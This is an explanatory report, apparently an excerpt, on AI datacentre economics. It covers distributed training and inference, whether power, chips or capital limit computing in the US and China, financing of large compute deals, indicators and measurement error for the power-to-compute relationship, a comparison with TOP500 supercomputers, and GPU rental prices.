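Whether splitting a large site into smaller ones is worth it depends mostly on how much time it saves. Over a chip's five-year life, running 5% slower loses about three months of work. Several smaller sites with that loss would get more work done than one large site if they started more than about three months sooner, leaving aside the extra cost of building and running them. Multi-year waits make such a head start quite likely in some regions.

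Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to use the largest sites they can get, and to split a training run across sites only when they must. It thinks they will prefer several sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each once a run needs more than 10 GW. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest runs will draw 4–16 GW by 2030, so some could pass 10 GW within a few years.

### Spreading out inference

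Inference is much easier to distribute, because chips serving different users don't need to exchange data. Only text has to travel between a site and its users.

By a rough calculation, a site exchanges far less data with its users than it does with other sites during training. A GB200 rack that produces 400,000 tokens a second, with eight input tokens for every output token, handles 3.6 million tokens a second. At about four bytes per token, that is 115 megabits a second. The smallest site in the 23-site design has about 1,530 racks, so it would exchange about 180 gigabits a second with its users. Each of its training links would carry 6 million gigabits a second.

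An inference site could in principle be as small as one rack that holds a whole model. But very small sites would lose the savings that large sites get on cooling, staff and permits. Long conversations also run more efficiently if each new message returns to the site that holds the user's KV cache, so operators can't send every request to whichever site has free chips.

Being close to users isn't very important for most AI services. Epoch AI calculates that spreading chips across a network like its 23-site ring would save at most about 25 milliseconds per request, while users often wait seconds for the first token. CSIS finds that Northern Virginia still attracts datacentres despite its long waits for power, partly because of its fibre networks and short delays to users. Those are better reasons to put ordinary cloud services there than chatbots.

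A company with enough users and chips can therefore add serving capacity wherever it finds power, even a few megawatts at a time.

### Large sites and oversight

Governments and researchers can easily find gigawatt sites, so some people worry that companies could hide frontier training by spreading it out. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider these fears overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough datacentre computing to train a frontier model, even if they combined several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large numbers of chips.

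The sites would also be hard to hide. Each of the 23 in Epoch AI's design would need at least 300 MW, and laying thousands of kilometres of fibre between them would involve a lot of visible construction. A company could use much smaller sites, but a 10 GW run would need a thousand sites of 10 MW each.

Reinforcement learning could weaken this argument because it needs less communication between sites. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, more than 800 separate machines generated answers for the model to train on, according to Epoch AI. They could use versions of the model that were a few updates old, so a slow connection didn't delay them. A frontier run of this kind would still need as many chips, but it might not need the large buildings or new fibre that make today's training easy to find.

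## Whether power, chips or money is the scarce input

More power adds computing capacity only where chips are idle for lack of it. Some American companies had such chips in late 2025 because they had nowhere to plug them in. China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips. Lack of money has held back smaller companies more than the leading AI developers.

### Why output follows the shorter input

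Power and chips are complements, meaning that each is worth little without the other. A company's computing capacity is roughly

C = min(power × computing per watt, chips × computing per chip)

where min means the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose a company has 100 MW of IT power and is installing Nvidia GB200s, which need about 2,170 watts each, counting their share of servers and networks. That is enough power for about 46,100 chips. What another 20 MW would add depends on how many chips the company owns.

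| GB200s owned | Running on 100 MW | Running on 120 MW | Gain in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 46,100 | 55,300 | 20% |
| 50,000 | 46,100 | 50,000 | 8.5% |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | None |

With 60,000 chips, the power elasticity of computing is 1. With 40,000 it is zero, because the company was already leaving 13 MW unused.

The formula slightly overstates how much a power shortage limits computing capacity. An operator short of power can run more chips at a lower power cap, which raised inference output by 10% in the earlier H100 example, or replace old chips with more efficient ones. An operator short of chips has fewer options, since giving a chip more power barely speeds it up.

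Different companies in a country can also face different shortages at the same time. If companies with 30% of the computing are short of power and the rest are short of chips, giving every company 20% more power raises total computing by only 6%.

Money buys both power and chips. It is the scarce input when a company could get the chips and the powered buildings at current prices but can't raise the funds.

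### The case that power is short

The best-known evidence comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that his problem at the time was a shortage of "warm shells", not chips. Warm shells are finished buildings with power and cooling ready for servers. Tom's Hardware quotes him describing "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in".

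Nadella didn't say how many chips were waiting, and a shortage of finished buildings can leave chips in a warehouse even when the grid has power to spare. But CSIS also reports that the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they had. According to The Information, the Texas grid operator could supply only eight buildings at OpenAI's Abilene site until new transmission lines were ready, while Oracle talked of building 20.

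New power plants also wait a long time to connect to the grid. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) summarises a Goldman Sachs report that counts about 2,600 GW of proposed US power plants and storage waiting for connections, more than twice the grid's current capacity. The median project takes about five years from application to operation. The 2,600 GW figure overstates the shortage because developers will never build many of these projects, but the delay still affects the ones they do build. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that PJM, the largest US grid, couldn't buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand.

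Equipment is another source of delay. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* reports that waits for large transformers have grown from months to years, and that gas turbines and engines are even harder to get. An OpenAI manager told The Information that the company had almost considered assembling its own transformers.

Forecasts of demand make these delays look more serious. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that the US would need at least 50 GW for AI by 2028. Anthropic expected a single frontier training run to need a 5 GW datacentre by then. A handful of competing developers would therefore need 20–25 GW for training, and inference would need at least as much again. The paper also cited outside forecasts for 2028, including 56 GW of IT power for AI in the US from SemiAnalysis and 117 GW worldwide from the think tank RAND.

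Anthropic published the estimate to argue for faster permits, so it had a reason to stress the need. Its figure for single sites now looks too high. The largest site running today has about 1.25 GW of IT power, and Ostrovsky expects the first phase of a new Meta datacentre to reach 1.7 GW in early 2028.

Anthropic's 50 GW total has held up better. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2024 that US AI demand would pass 28 GW in 2026, and *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes that forecast as very accurate. Demand would go from 28 GW to 50 GW in two years if it grew 34% a year, which is much slower than recent growth. The US could therefore meet Anthropic's estimate and still have less power than AI companies want.

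Liu (2026) reports a newer and more alarming forecast in *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, an article for China's Xinhua news agency. Morgan Stanley expects 97 GW of US datacentre demand by 2028 and a shortfall of 70 GW. The 97 GW is presumably new demand, since Liu puts the datacentres already running at 49 GW, and a shortfall of 70 GW out of a total of 97 would leave less power than they use now. Morgan Stanley also calculates that generating power at datacentres, with gas generators, fuel cells and nuclear projects, would cut the shortfall by more than half, to 33 GW.

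### The case that companies can buy their way around the grid

In December 2025, Epoch AI published *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, which argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky gives the main reason in a later Epoch AI guide. Energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford to power them, even at a high price.

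By the earlier estimates, five years of electricity for an H100 costs about a tenth as much as the chip, so doubling the price of electricity would add only about 9% to the combined cost of the chip and its electricity.

Generating equipment is cheap too. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that a hypothetical US government project with 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW. They estimated that gas plants to supply it would cost about $8 billion, compared with hardware spending of around $230 billion a year.

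Berg and Ho's power figure is too low because it includes a factor of 0.4 for utilisation, and chips at 40% utilisation can still draw close to full power. Without that factor, the project needs 18.5 GW, so the 8.8 GW of gas plants already planned for 2027 would not be enough to power it, contrary to their suggestion. But plants for 18.5 GW would still cost only about $20 billion, so their point about cost still holds.

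Opening a datacentre sooner is worth far more than cheap electricity. Liu reports an estimate by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that each quarter of delay costs a 1 GW datacentre about $10 billion in revenue. A gigawatt of gas plants costs about $1.1 billion at Berg and Ho's prices. Huang's estimate may be high because his company sells the chips, and revenue isn't profit, but even a tenth of that sum would nearly pay for the plants.

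xAI rented portable gas turbines because the wait for grid power was so long, according to CSIS. Ostrovsky notes that the turbines helped bring a 140 MW datacentre online in 122 days. More recently, xAI has installed eight generators in Mississippi that are made from aircraft engines, according to Liu.

The turbine shortage was also far easier to get around than many had feared, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), who analyse datacentres for SemiAnalysis. GE Vernova and Siemens had limited output, but other suppliers, including Bloom Energy, Bergen Engines and Wärtsilä, did well in the market for on-site power. The grid still serves most US datacentre demand, but the analysts expect that by 2028 on-site generation will power more than half of the datacentres built each year.

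Solar power with batteries is another option, although Ostrovsky points out that today's batteries run down after a few hours. A datacentre that runs all night would need a lot of them or a second source of power.

This argument is stronger on price than on how quickly supply can grow. If turbine factories are full, a company that pays more only moves ahead of another buyer. Some delays have little to do with price. After regulators blocked a permit for a New Mexico site's gas pipeline, Oracle warned the developer in September 2026 that it would postpone payments if the site wasn't ready in 2028. Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects that developers had cancelled or significantly delayed since January 2026, and linked 76 of them to local opposition.

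Both sides agree that the grid is slow. They disagree about whether other power sources can grow fast enough, which depends heavily on demand. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an unofficial summary of the views of SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, reports that he thinks the US can add 20 GW a year. The next table starts from SemiAnalysis's figure of 28 GW in 2026 and compares that supply with two rates of demand growth.

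| Year | Supply, adding 20 GW a year | Demand, growing 34% a year | Demand, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 28 GW | 28 GW | 28 GW |
| 2027 | 48 GW | 37 GW | 56 GW |
| 2028 | 68 GW | 50 GW | 112 GW |
| 2029 | 88 GW | 67 GW | 224 GW |

Supply in 2028 easily covers Anthropic's 50 GW, but falls 44 GW short if demand doubles every year, as Ostrovsky says datacentre power requirements have been doing. The supply column may be too low, because manufacturers can expand their factories when they expect years of orders. Horton (2026) argues in *AI is going to run out of power* that AI companies need to start paying for that expansion now, because tenfold growth every five years would take US AI datacentres from 50 GW in 2030 to 500 GW in 2035.

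### Flexible connections

The grid also has spare capacity for most of the year, because many power plants run only when demand peaks. In 2025, Norris and colleagues estimated that the US grid could supply another 76 GW if the new customers used less power during peaks, cutting their annual energy use by 0.25%.

A 0.25% cut equals 22 hours a year with no power, or 44 hours at half power. If computing falls in proportion to power, a datacentre loses about 0.25% of its annual output. An operator that would otherwise wait years for an ordinary connection should gladly accept that loss. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, expects users to notice slower and less reliable AI services at peak times but considers the trade well worthwhile.

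Ostrovsky is more cautious and points out that datacentres would already be doing this if it were easy. An operator has to reduce its load when the grid needs it, even in the middle of a training run. The 76 GW is also a national total, so it doesn't guarantee that the lines to a particular site can carry more power.

Flexible connections can provide this gain only once. If demand doubles every year, 76 GW would cover the table's 44 GW gap in 2028 but not the 136 GW gap in 2029.

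### Chips, packaging and memory

A chip is itself made from complementary parts. A piece of silicon called a logic die does the arithmetic, and a stack of memory dies called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies it with data very quickly. Manufacturers mount the logic and memory side by side on a base with very dense wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Nvidia's Blackwell has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. If a factory has enough logic dies for a million Blackwells but enough memory for only 700,000, it can make only 700,000.

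In 2025, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were the main limits on how many AI chips the industry could make. SK Hynix, a leading memory maker, had sold all the HBM it could produce through 2026. Memory was still short in late 2026, and the IEA forecasts that the shortage will last at least another year.

The shortage of packaging capacity seems to have eased somewhat. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their total computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom almost certainly needed more packaging capacity to do this, although it may have taken some from other chipmakers.

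Demand for packaging will keep rising even if the number of chips doesn't, because packages are getting larger. In 2026, the largest packages from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, hold silicon covering 5.5 times the biggest area a chipmaking machine can print at once. Epoch AI reports that TSMC plans to raise this to 14 times in 2028. Making the same number of the largest packages would then take about 2.5 times as much packaged area.

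Chip output has nevertheless grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

If chips become 40% more efficient each year, each year's new chips need 1.8 times as much power as the previous year's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. They would need about 19 GW of IT power at Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, or somewhat less, since Rubin chips should be more efficient.

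This growth is evidence against a general power shortage so far, since companies would not keep buying so many more chips if they had no prospect of running them. But it is weak evidence about any one company, because buyers order chips well in advance and the ones in Nadella's inventory also count as sold.

Computing as a whole is scarce, so a shortage of any one input matters a great deal. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. The demand estimate relies on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes. Even so, Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes AI companies rationing their services by limiting how much subscribers can use and sending easy questions to smaller models. Too few chips or too little power could cause this, so rationing alone isn't enough to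 tell which one is short.

### Whether companies can raise the money

An article in The Information calls capital the main bottleneck, citing Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing costs as much as $50 billion. The article draws on a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These cloud companies are much smaller than Microsoft or Google, so they have less cash and probably pay more to borrow.

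Anthropic is a good test of whether a leading developer faces the same problem. In November 2025, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for the plan.

About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than 1 GW of Google TPU systems. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

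| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise, but charged 2.75 percentage points more than on A2. Some of that difference compensates investors for a separate risk, because holders of B are repaid last.

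Another $15.2 billion pays for five datacentres with 1.43 GW of IT power, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent on Anthropic's behalf. Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The developers mainly contributed land with permits and a large power connection already arranged. Anthropic could use borrowed money to get around the grid queue only because other companies had joined the queue earlier.

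Per gigawatt, the loans come to about $11 billion for buildings and at most $34.5 billion for chips. The total is close to Huang's $50 billion, and the split confirms that chips account for most of the cost.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. There is good evidence for this in the case of Anthropic, whose annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026, but a developer with slower growth might not get the same terms. Much of the lending also depends on promises from Broadcom and Google. If several AI companies failed at once, Broadcom and Google would have to pay while their own sales were falling, and lenders might then value those promises less.

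Money could become a tighter limit if growth continues. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year. If the computing sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year while computing per dollar improves by 30% a year, the rate Berg and Ho assume, spending has to grow about 1.9-fold a year, reaching about $3.7 trillion a year after two years. At that growth rate, total spending would reach in a little over three years the roughly $7.6 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects for 2026 to 2031. The Goldman Sachs forecast therefore implies that growth in computing will slow, that chips will get cheaper faster, or both.

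Delays in getting power also make borrowing harder, because a datacentre earns nothing until it opens. Goldman Sachs expects debt to fund about 35% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, so lenders increasingly care whether a site will get its power on time.

### China's power and Huawei's chips

China has the opposite shortage. Rui Ma, who runs the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI centres in 2025 and found that people there considered energy a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). Her account is only an impression, but construction figures support it. China added over 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with several dozen GW in the US, according to Anthropic's report.

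Advanced chips are much harder for China to get, because US export controls restrict both the chips and the machines for making them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. They are slower than Nvidia's, so they add up to only 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's chip production. Epoch AI thinks Chinese factories will supply enough for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Another 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. The remaining 750,000 use a slower type of memory, and Huawei designed them mainly for prefill, which needs less memory bandwidth. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

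As China produces more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's main limit should shift from memory supply toward chip speed. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its lead in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold.

Power is far from limiting how many of Huawei's AI chips can run, so doubling China's electricity supply would add almost no AI computing. Huawei's site in Horinger has about 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and at that ratio the company's entire 2026 output needs less than 2 GW. Even if the power plants China added in 2024 ran only a quarter of the time on average, the chips would use about 2% of those plants' output.

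Huawei can therefore choose designs that use a lot of power. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips with fast connections, while Nvidia's GB200 rack links 72 chips. If each Ascend chip has the average speed and power of those at Horinger, CloudMatrix has about 1.5 times the computing capacity of the GB200 rack and needs 3.7 times the IT power. Linking more chips this way helps weak chips work together on a big model, so Huawei uses more electricity, which is plentiful in China, to get more out of scarce chips. An American company waiting for a grid connection would have much less reason to do the same.

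### Which constraint held where and when

These judgements are about the next megawatt, if nothing else changes. They are firmest for China and for Microsoft in late 2025.

| Place and time | Scarcest input | What more power alone would add |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | H100s | Very little |
| Microsoft, late 2025 | Buildings with power | A nearly proportional gain, until the stored chips ran out |
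| Large US developers, late 2026 | Powered sites for some, chips and memory for others | A gain only at companies with chips waiting |
| Smaller cloud companies, 2025–26 | Money, by their own account | Little, unless the power also helped them borrow |
| China, 2025–26 | HBM and advanced chips | Almost nothing |

Over a few years, companies can adjust their chip orders to the power they expect to have. They have good reason to, because a chip that sits in a warehouse for a year is competing with newer ones by the time it is installed. A lasting power shortage would therefore show up mostly as smaller chip orders, and few companies would again have the kind of inventory Nadella described.

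## What measurements would show the relationship weakening

The link between power and computing is weakening if a new megawatt adds less useful computing than earlier ones did with the same kind of chip. The best evidence would be several years of figures for power, installed chips and useful output at the same sites. AI companies rarely publish all three, so outsiders have to infer the answer from partial indicators.

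### Indicators and proposed thresholds

The first five rows of the table cover the factors in the identity, and the last two test whether power is the input in short supply. The thresholds are proposals, because there are no accepted standards.

| What to measure | Best public source | Proposed sign of weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Peak PUE at new sites | Permits and company efficiency reports | The average rises by 0.1 within two years |
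| Accelerators' share of site power | Server specifications | It falls below 35%, from 41% for the GB200 |
| Rated computing per megawatt at new sites | Epoch AI's site data | It grows less than 15% a year for two years |
| Utilisation as training runs grow | Developers' technical reports | Four times as many chips do less than three times the useful work |
| Inference output per megawatt, for the same model and speed | AA-AgentPerf and InferenceX for single systems, operators for whole sites | Twice as many identical racks serve less than 1.8 times as many users |
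| Powered space without chips | Company filings, thermal images of sites | More than 20% is still empty a year after connection |
| Chips without power | Chip sales compared with working sites | Chips wait no more than about a quarter of a year for power |

The accelerators' share of site power could plausibly fall to the threshold. If agents' tools need ordinary processors that draw another 300 watts per GPU, as in the earlier example, the GB200's share falls to about 36%.

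Slower growth in rated computing per megawatt would make forecasts based on gigawatts too high if they assume faster progress, but doubling a site's power would still double its computing.

The training threshold corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.8, slightly worse than the 0.85 in the 2024 test on 2,048 GPUs. Both runs must use the same number format and be at the same stage of training, or the comparison will mostly reflect differences in format or stage.

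The sign that the relationship is weakening is that the backlog of chips without power disappears, although a growing backlog is easy to mistake for that sign. Some backlog is normal because chips take time to install. If quarterly chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year and installation takes one quarter, about 20% of all the capacity ever sold is waiting to be installed. If installation takes two quarters, 37% is waiting.

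Sales data can't yet measure the backlog reliably. Epoch AI estimates that its site data covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Chips missing from the site data could be in warehouses or at sites that Epoch AI hasn't found.

### A worked example

Suppose a company doubles its IT power in a year. Each chip, old or new, needs 2 kW, including its share of the power for servers and networks. The old chips are rated at 2.5 times the speed of an H100, and the new ones at 3 times.

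| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power capacity | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
| Accelerators installed | 500,000 | 850,000 |
| IT power the accelerators need | 1,000 MW | 1,700 MW |
| Rated computing, H100-equivalents | 1,250,000 | 2,300,000 |
| Utilisation | 25% | 22% |
| Useful computing (rated computing × utilisation) | 312,500 | 506,000 |

Useful computing grew 1.62-fold while power doubled, an elasticity of 0.70. The second 1,000 MW added 38% less than the first.

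To find out why, we can start from what the company might have expected: a full site, new chips 40% better than the old ones and unchanged utilisation. Then we change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Useful computing | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as expected | 750,000 | |
| New chips are only 20% better | 687,500 | 62,500 |
| 150,000 of the new chips are missing | 575,000 | 112,500 |
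| Utilisation falls to 22% | 506,000 | 69,000 |

The missing chips account for the largest share of the loss, although the exact split depends on the order of the steps. Slower chip improvement alone would have left the elasticity at 1.14, so it can't explain a figure below 1.

The company's totals don't explain why the chips are missing or why utilisation fell. Those questions need other evidence.

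| Cause | Powered space | Utilisation while chips are busy | Hours busy | Rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower chip improvement | Full | Unchanged | Unchanged | Old chips keep more of their value |
| Communication losses | Full | Falls, mainly in the largest runs | Unchanged | Little direct effect |
| Chip shortage | Partly empty | Unchanged | High | Rise |
| Weak demand | Partly empty | Unchanged in similar jobs | Fall | Fall |

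If the company has ordered the missing chips and customers are waiting for them, the cause is a chip shortage. If it has cancelled orders and its existing chips are idle more often, the cause is weak demand.

Measuring busy hours separately from speed helps to explain the fall in utilisation. If the chips were busy 90% of the time in both years, their utilisation while busy fell from 27.8% to 24.4%. That points to communication losses, especially if a smaller run on the same chips still reaches 28%. If utilisation while busy stayed at 27.8%, the chips were busy only 79% of the time in the second year. Weak demand could cause that, but so could failures and restarts, so the company's repair logs matter too.

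A chip shortage can also look like slow chip improvement, because a company that can't get the newest chips may install older ones. Comparing the installed chips with the supplier's newest data sheet would show whether the company had done so.

### Scientific supercomputers as a precedent

The long record of government supercomputers shows what happens when power and budgets stop growing quickly. In the late 2000s, US planners aimed to build a machine that could run at an exaflop, or 10¹⁸ operations a second on 64-bit numbers, using about 20 MW. They chose that power target partly to keep the electricity bill affordable.

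TOP500 ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test in which they solve a very large set of equations. The figures below come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

| Machine | Measured speed, exaflops | Power | Power per exaflop | Share of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku, Japan | 0.44 | 29.9 MW | 67.6 MW | 82% |
| Frontier, US | 1.35 | 24.6 MW | 18.2 MW | 66% |
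| Aurora, US | 1.01 | 38.7 MW | 38.2 MW | 51% |
| El Capitan, US | 1.81 | 29.7 MW | 16.4 MW | 64% |
| JUPITER Booster, Germany | 1.00 | 15.8 MW | 15.8 MW | 82% |
| LineShine, China | 2.20 | 42.2 MW | 19.2 MW | 80% |

Frontier, the first US machine to pass an exaflop, draws more than 20 MW in total but less than the target of 20 MW per exaflop. Aurora draws nearly twice the target per exaflop.

The combined speed of the 500 machines grew roughly 1.8-fold a year until about 2013 and roughly 1.4-fold a year after that. In the six years between Fugaku, which led the list in 2020, and LineShine, which leads it now, the leader's power rose by only 41%, about as much as the record AI site's power rises in five months. The leader's speed rose fivefold over the same period. More power accounts for about a fifth of that growth, compared with 70% for record AI sites. Tight budgets and power limits explain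 only part of the slowdown after 2013, because chips also improved more slowly after Dennard scaling ended.

But growth can slow even while added power still brings more computing capacity. JUPITER Booster and KAIROS, a small French machine, have the same processors, server design and network. JUPITER is 328 times as fast and does 63.3 billion operations per joule, compared with 73.3 billion for KAIROS. Speed therefore rises almost in proportion to power between the two machines, with an elasticity of 0.98. TOP500 lists a power figure for KAIROS that doesn't match the machine's efficiency rating, but using that figure gives 0.99.

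If AI companies' power growth fell to the supercomputers' 6% a year while efficiency kept improving by 40%, their computing capacity would grow by about 50% a year. Power would still matter as much as before, but companies would be adding much less of it.

The comparison with AI sites is limited because governments set most supercomputer budgets, while AI companies can spend more when they have the revenue or investment. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading company-owned AI supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones.

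The TOP500 list also leaves out most of the computing capacity built during the AI boom. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes running HPL, the list's benchmark, as a distraction for owners of private clusters. Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest in its history, according to *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (Xinhua, 2026).

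翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that total performance rose just 4.4% in six months, and the organisers think growth has moved to AI datacentres. Half-yearly growth is also a very noisy measure, because the total rose 25% in the previous six months and LineShine alone accounted for 59% of that increase.

The HPL benchmark measures 64-bit arithmetic, which matters little for AI. LineShine, which has no accelerators, is 21% faster than El Capitan on HPL but less than half as fast on a related test that allows numbers with fewer bits. El Capitan does 17% more computing per watt than LineShine on HPL and about three times as much on the other test.

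### How much measurement error could hide

TOP500 has measured speed and power for most of the leading machines, but outsiders have to estimate both for most AI sites. Epoch AI's six sources put the power of each building at Abilene between 139 and 190 MW. The highest figure is 37% above the lowest, which is nearly as much as computing per watt improves in a year.

A useful test needs separate evidence for a site's chips and its power, such as a chip count from the company and a power estimate from permits or cooling equipment, because Epoch AI usually calculates one from the other.

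Even then, Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth only about 80% of the time. Suppose the chip counts are exact and the power errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If we compare n sites from one year with n different sites from the next, error can change the ratio of the two averages by a factor of up to

1.4^√(2 ÷ n)

in 80% of cases. For a single site each year, that is a factor of 1.61. Computing per megawatt could fall by 38% without the estimates showing any fall. If it actually rose by 40%, the estimates could show a 13% drop.

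Adding sites reduces the error only if the sites' errors are independent. Epoch AI uses the same server overheads for many sites, so a new server design could make all of one year's estimates wrong in the same direction. The last column assumes that a quarter of the error variance is shared.

| Sites measured each year | Fall that could stay hidden, independent errors | Fall that could stay hidden, partly shared errors |
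|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 10 | 14% | 24% |
| 25 | 9% | 22% |
| 100 | 5% | 21% |

If rated computing per megawatt grew 15% a year instead of 40%, it would be 18% below the old trend after one year and 33% below it after two. With 25 sites and partly shared errors, only the second shortfall would be large enough to distinguish from error. The proposed threshold therefore requires two years of slow growth.

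Opening dates add more uncertainty. Epoch AI allows for errors of three months at record-setting sites and six months elsewhere. If computing per megawatt improves by 40% a year, a six-month error changes its expected value by 18%.

Mixing definitions can create even larger changes:

- New Carlisle's 818,000 H100-equivalents come to 789 for each megawatt now operating. Dividing them by the 1,925 MW that Epoch AI expects the site to reach gives 425, an apparent fall of 46%. An announcement is only a claim on power, as Mytton points out, and any of several constraints can stop a company from using it.
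- If a site draws 70% of its capacity on average, switching from capacity to draw raises its computing per megawatt by 43%.
- Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit ratings doubles an H100's computing without changing the chip.

OpenAI is the best case among developers because it has disclosed its power for three years in a row. But Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 is wide, from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, or 660 to 1,150 per megawatt.

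Undisclosed utilisation also makes the relationship harder to measure. Recent large training runs used between 19% and 25% of their chips' rated speed. A fall from 25% to 19% would remove almost a quarter of a site's useful computing without showing up in satellite images or electricity meter readings.

National totals are uncertain too. Uptime Institute (2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study whose upper estimate of US datacentre power use in 2025 is about 50% above its lower one. The gap grows to nearly 80% by 2028.

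### GPU rental prices

Chip rental prices react quickly and are hard for companies to hide. High prices mean that working chips with power are scarce, which is evidence against weak demand, but they can't be used to tell whether chips or power are in short supply.

| Price measure | Date in 2026 | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100, transaction index | Mid-October | $2.74 |
| H100, median advertised price | 12–18 October | $3.53 |
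| B200, implied price | 28 November | $9.52 |
| B300, implied price | 28 November | $10.85 |

The H100 prices, from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), differ by 29% in the same month. The Blackwell prices come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200's rise and the B300's fall cut the B300's premium over the B200 from about 27% to 14% in a single week, so a weekly change is weak evidence.

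Longer-term price trends suggest strong demand. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rents had risen 40% by spring 2026 and attributes this to a surge in demand for AI services. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) finds that the median posted price for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The chips and providers in that sample change from month to month, so some of the rise may reflect the addition of more expensive chips. Prices for GPUs released from 2020 to 2023 rose much less, from $1.35 to $1.60.

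Rents also respond to product launches and sudden deliveries. The investor Tunguz notes that the B200's premium over the H200 shrank to $0.28 an hour in November 2025 as supply surged, then widened to $1.80 after new AI models appeared. Neither change is more than slight evidence of how well power turns into computing.

An index that combines several kinds of price should be steadier. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes one that blends market quotes with surveys of contract prices. Futures could add information about expected scarcity. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) reports that the exchange operator CME planned to list futures on H100 and B200 GPU rental prices.

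To tell whether chips or power are in short supply, we can compare the price of renting installed chips with the price of buying uninstalled ones. Both should rise in a chip shortage. In a power shortage, rents should rise while uninstalled chips lose value, and leases on buildings with power should become more expensive.

A reasonable test for weak demand would be a 30% fall in contract rents for the newest chips over six months, together with more empty powered space. Rents on old chips are a poor test because they normally fall as better chips arrive. Owners also keep chips running long after demand weakens, because power costs little compared with rent. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the 2 kW of site power for an H100 costs 20 cents an hour, or 7% of the hourly rental price in October transactions.

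### Signs often mistaken for weakening

Several kinds of good or neutral news can look like a weaker link between power and computing:

- Better algorithms reduce the power needed for a task. If a new training method halves the operations needed for a model, the developer can train it with half the energy, but each megawatt still performs as many operations as before. The developer may use the saving to train a larger model.
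- Power caps lower computing per chip, even where they raise computing per watt.
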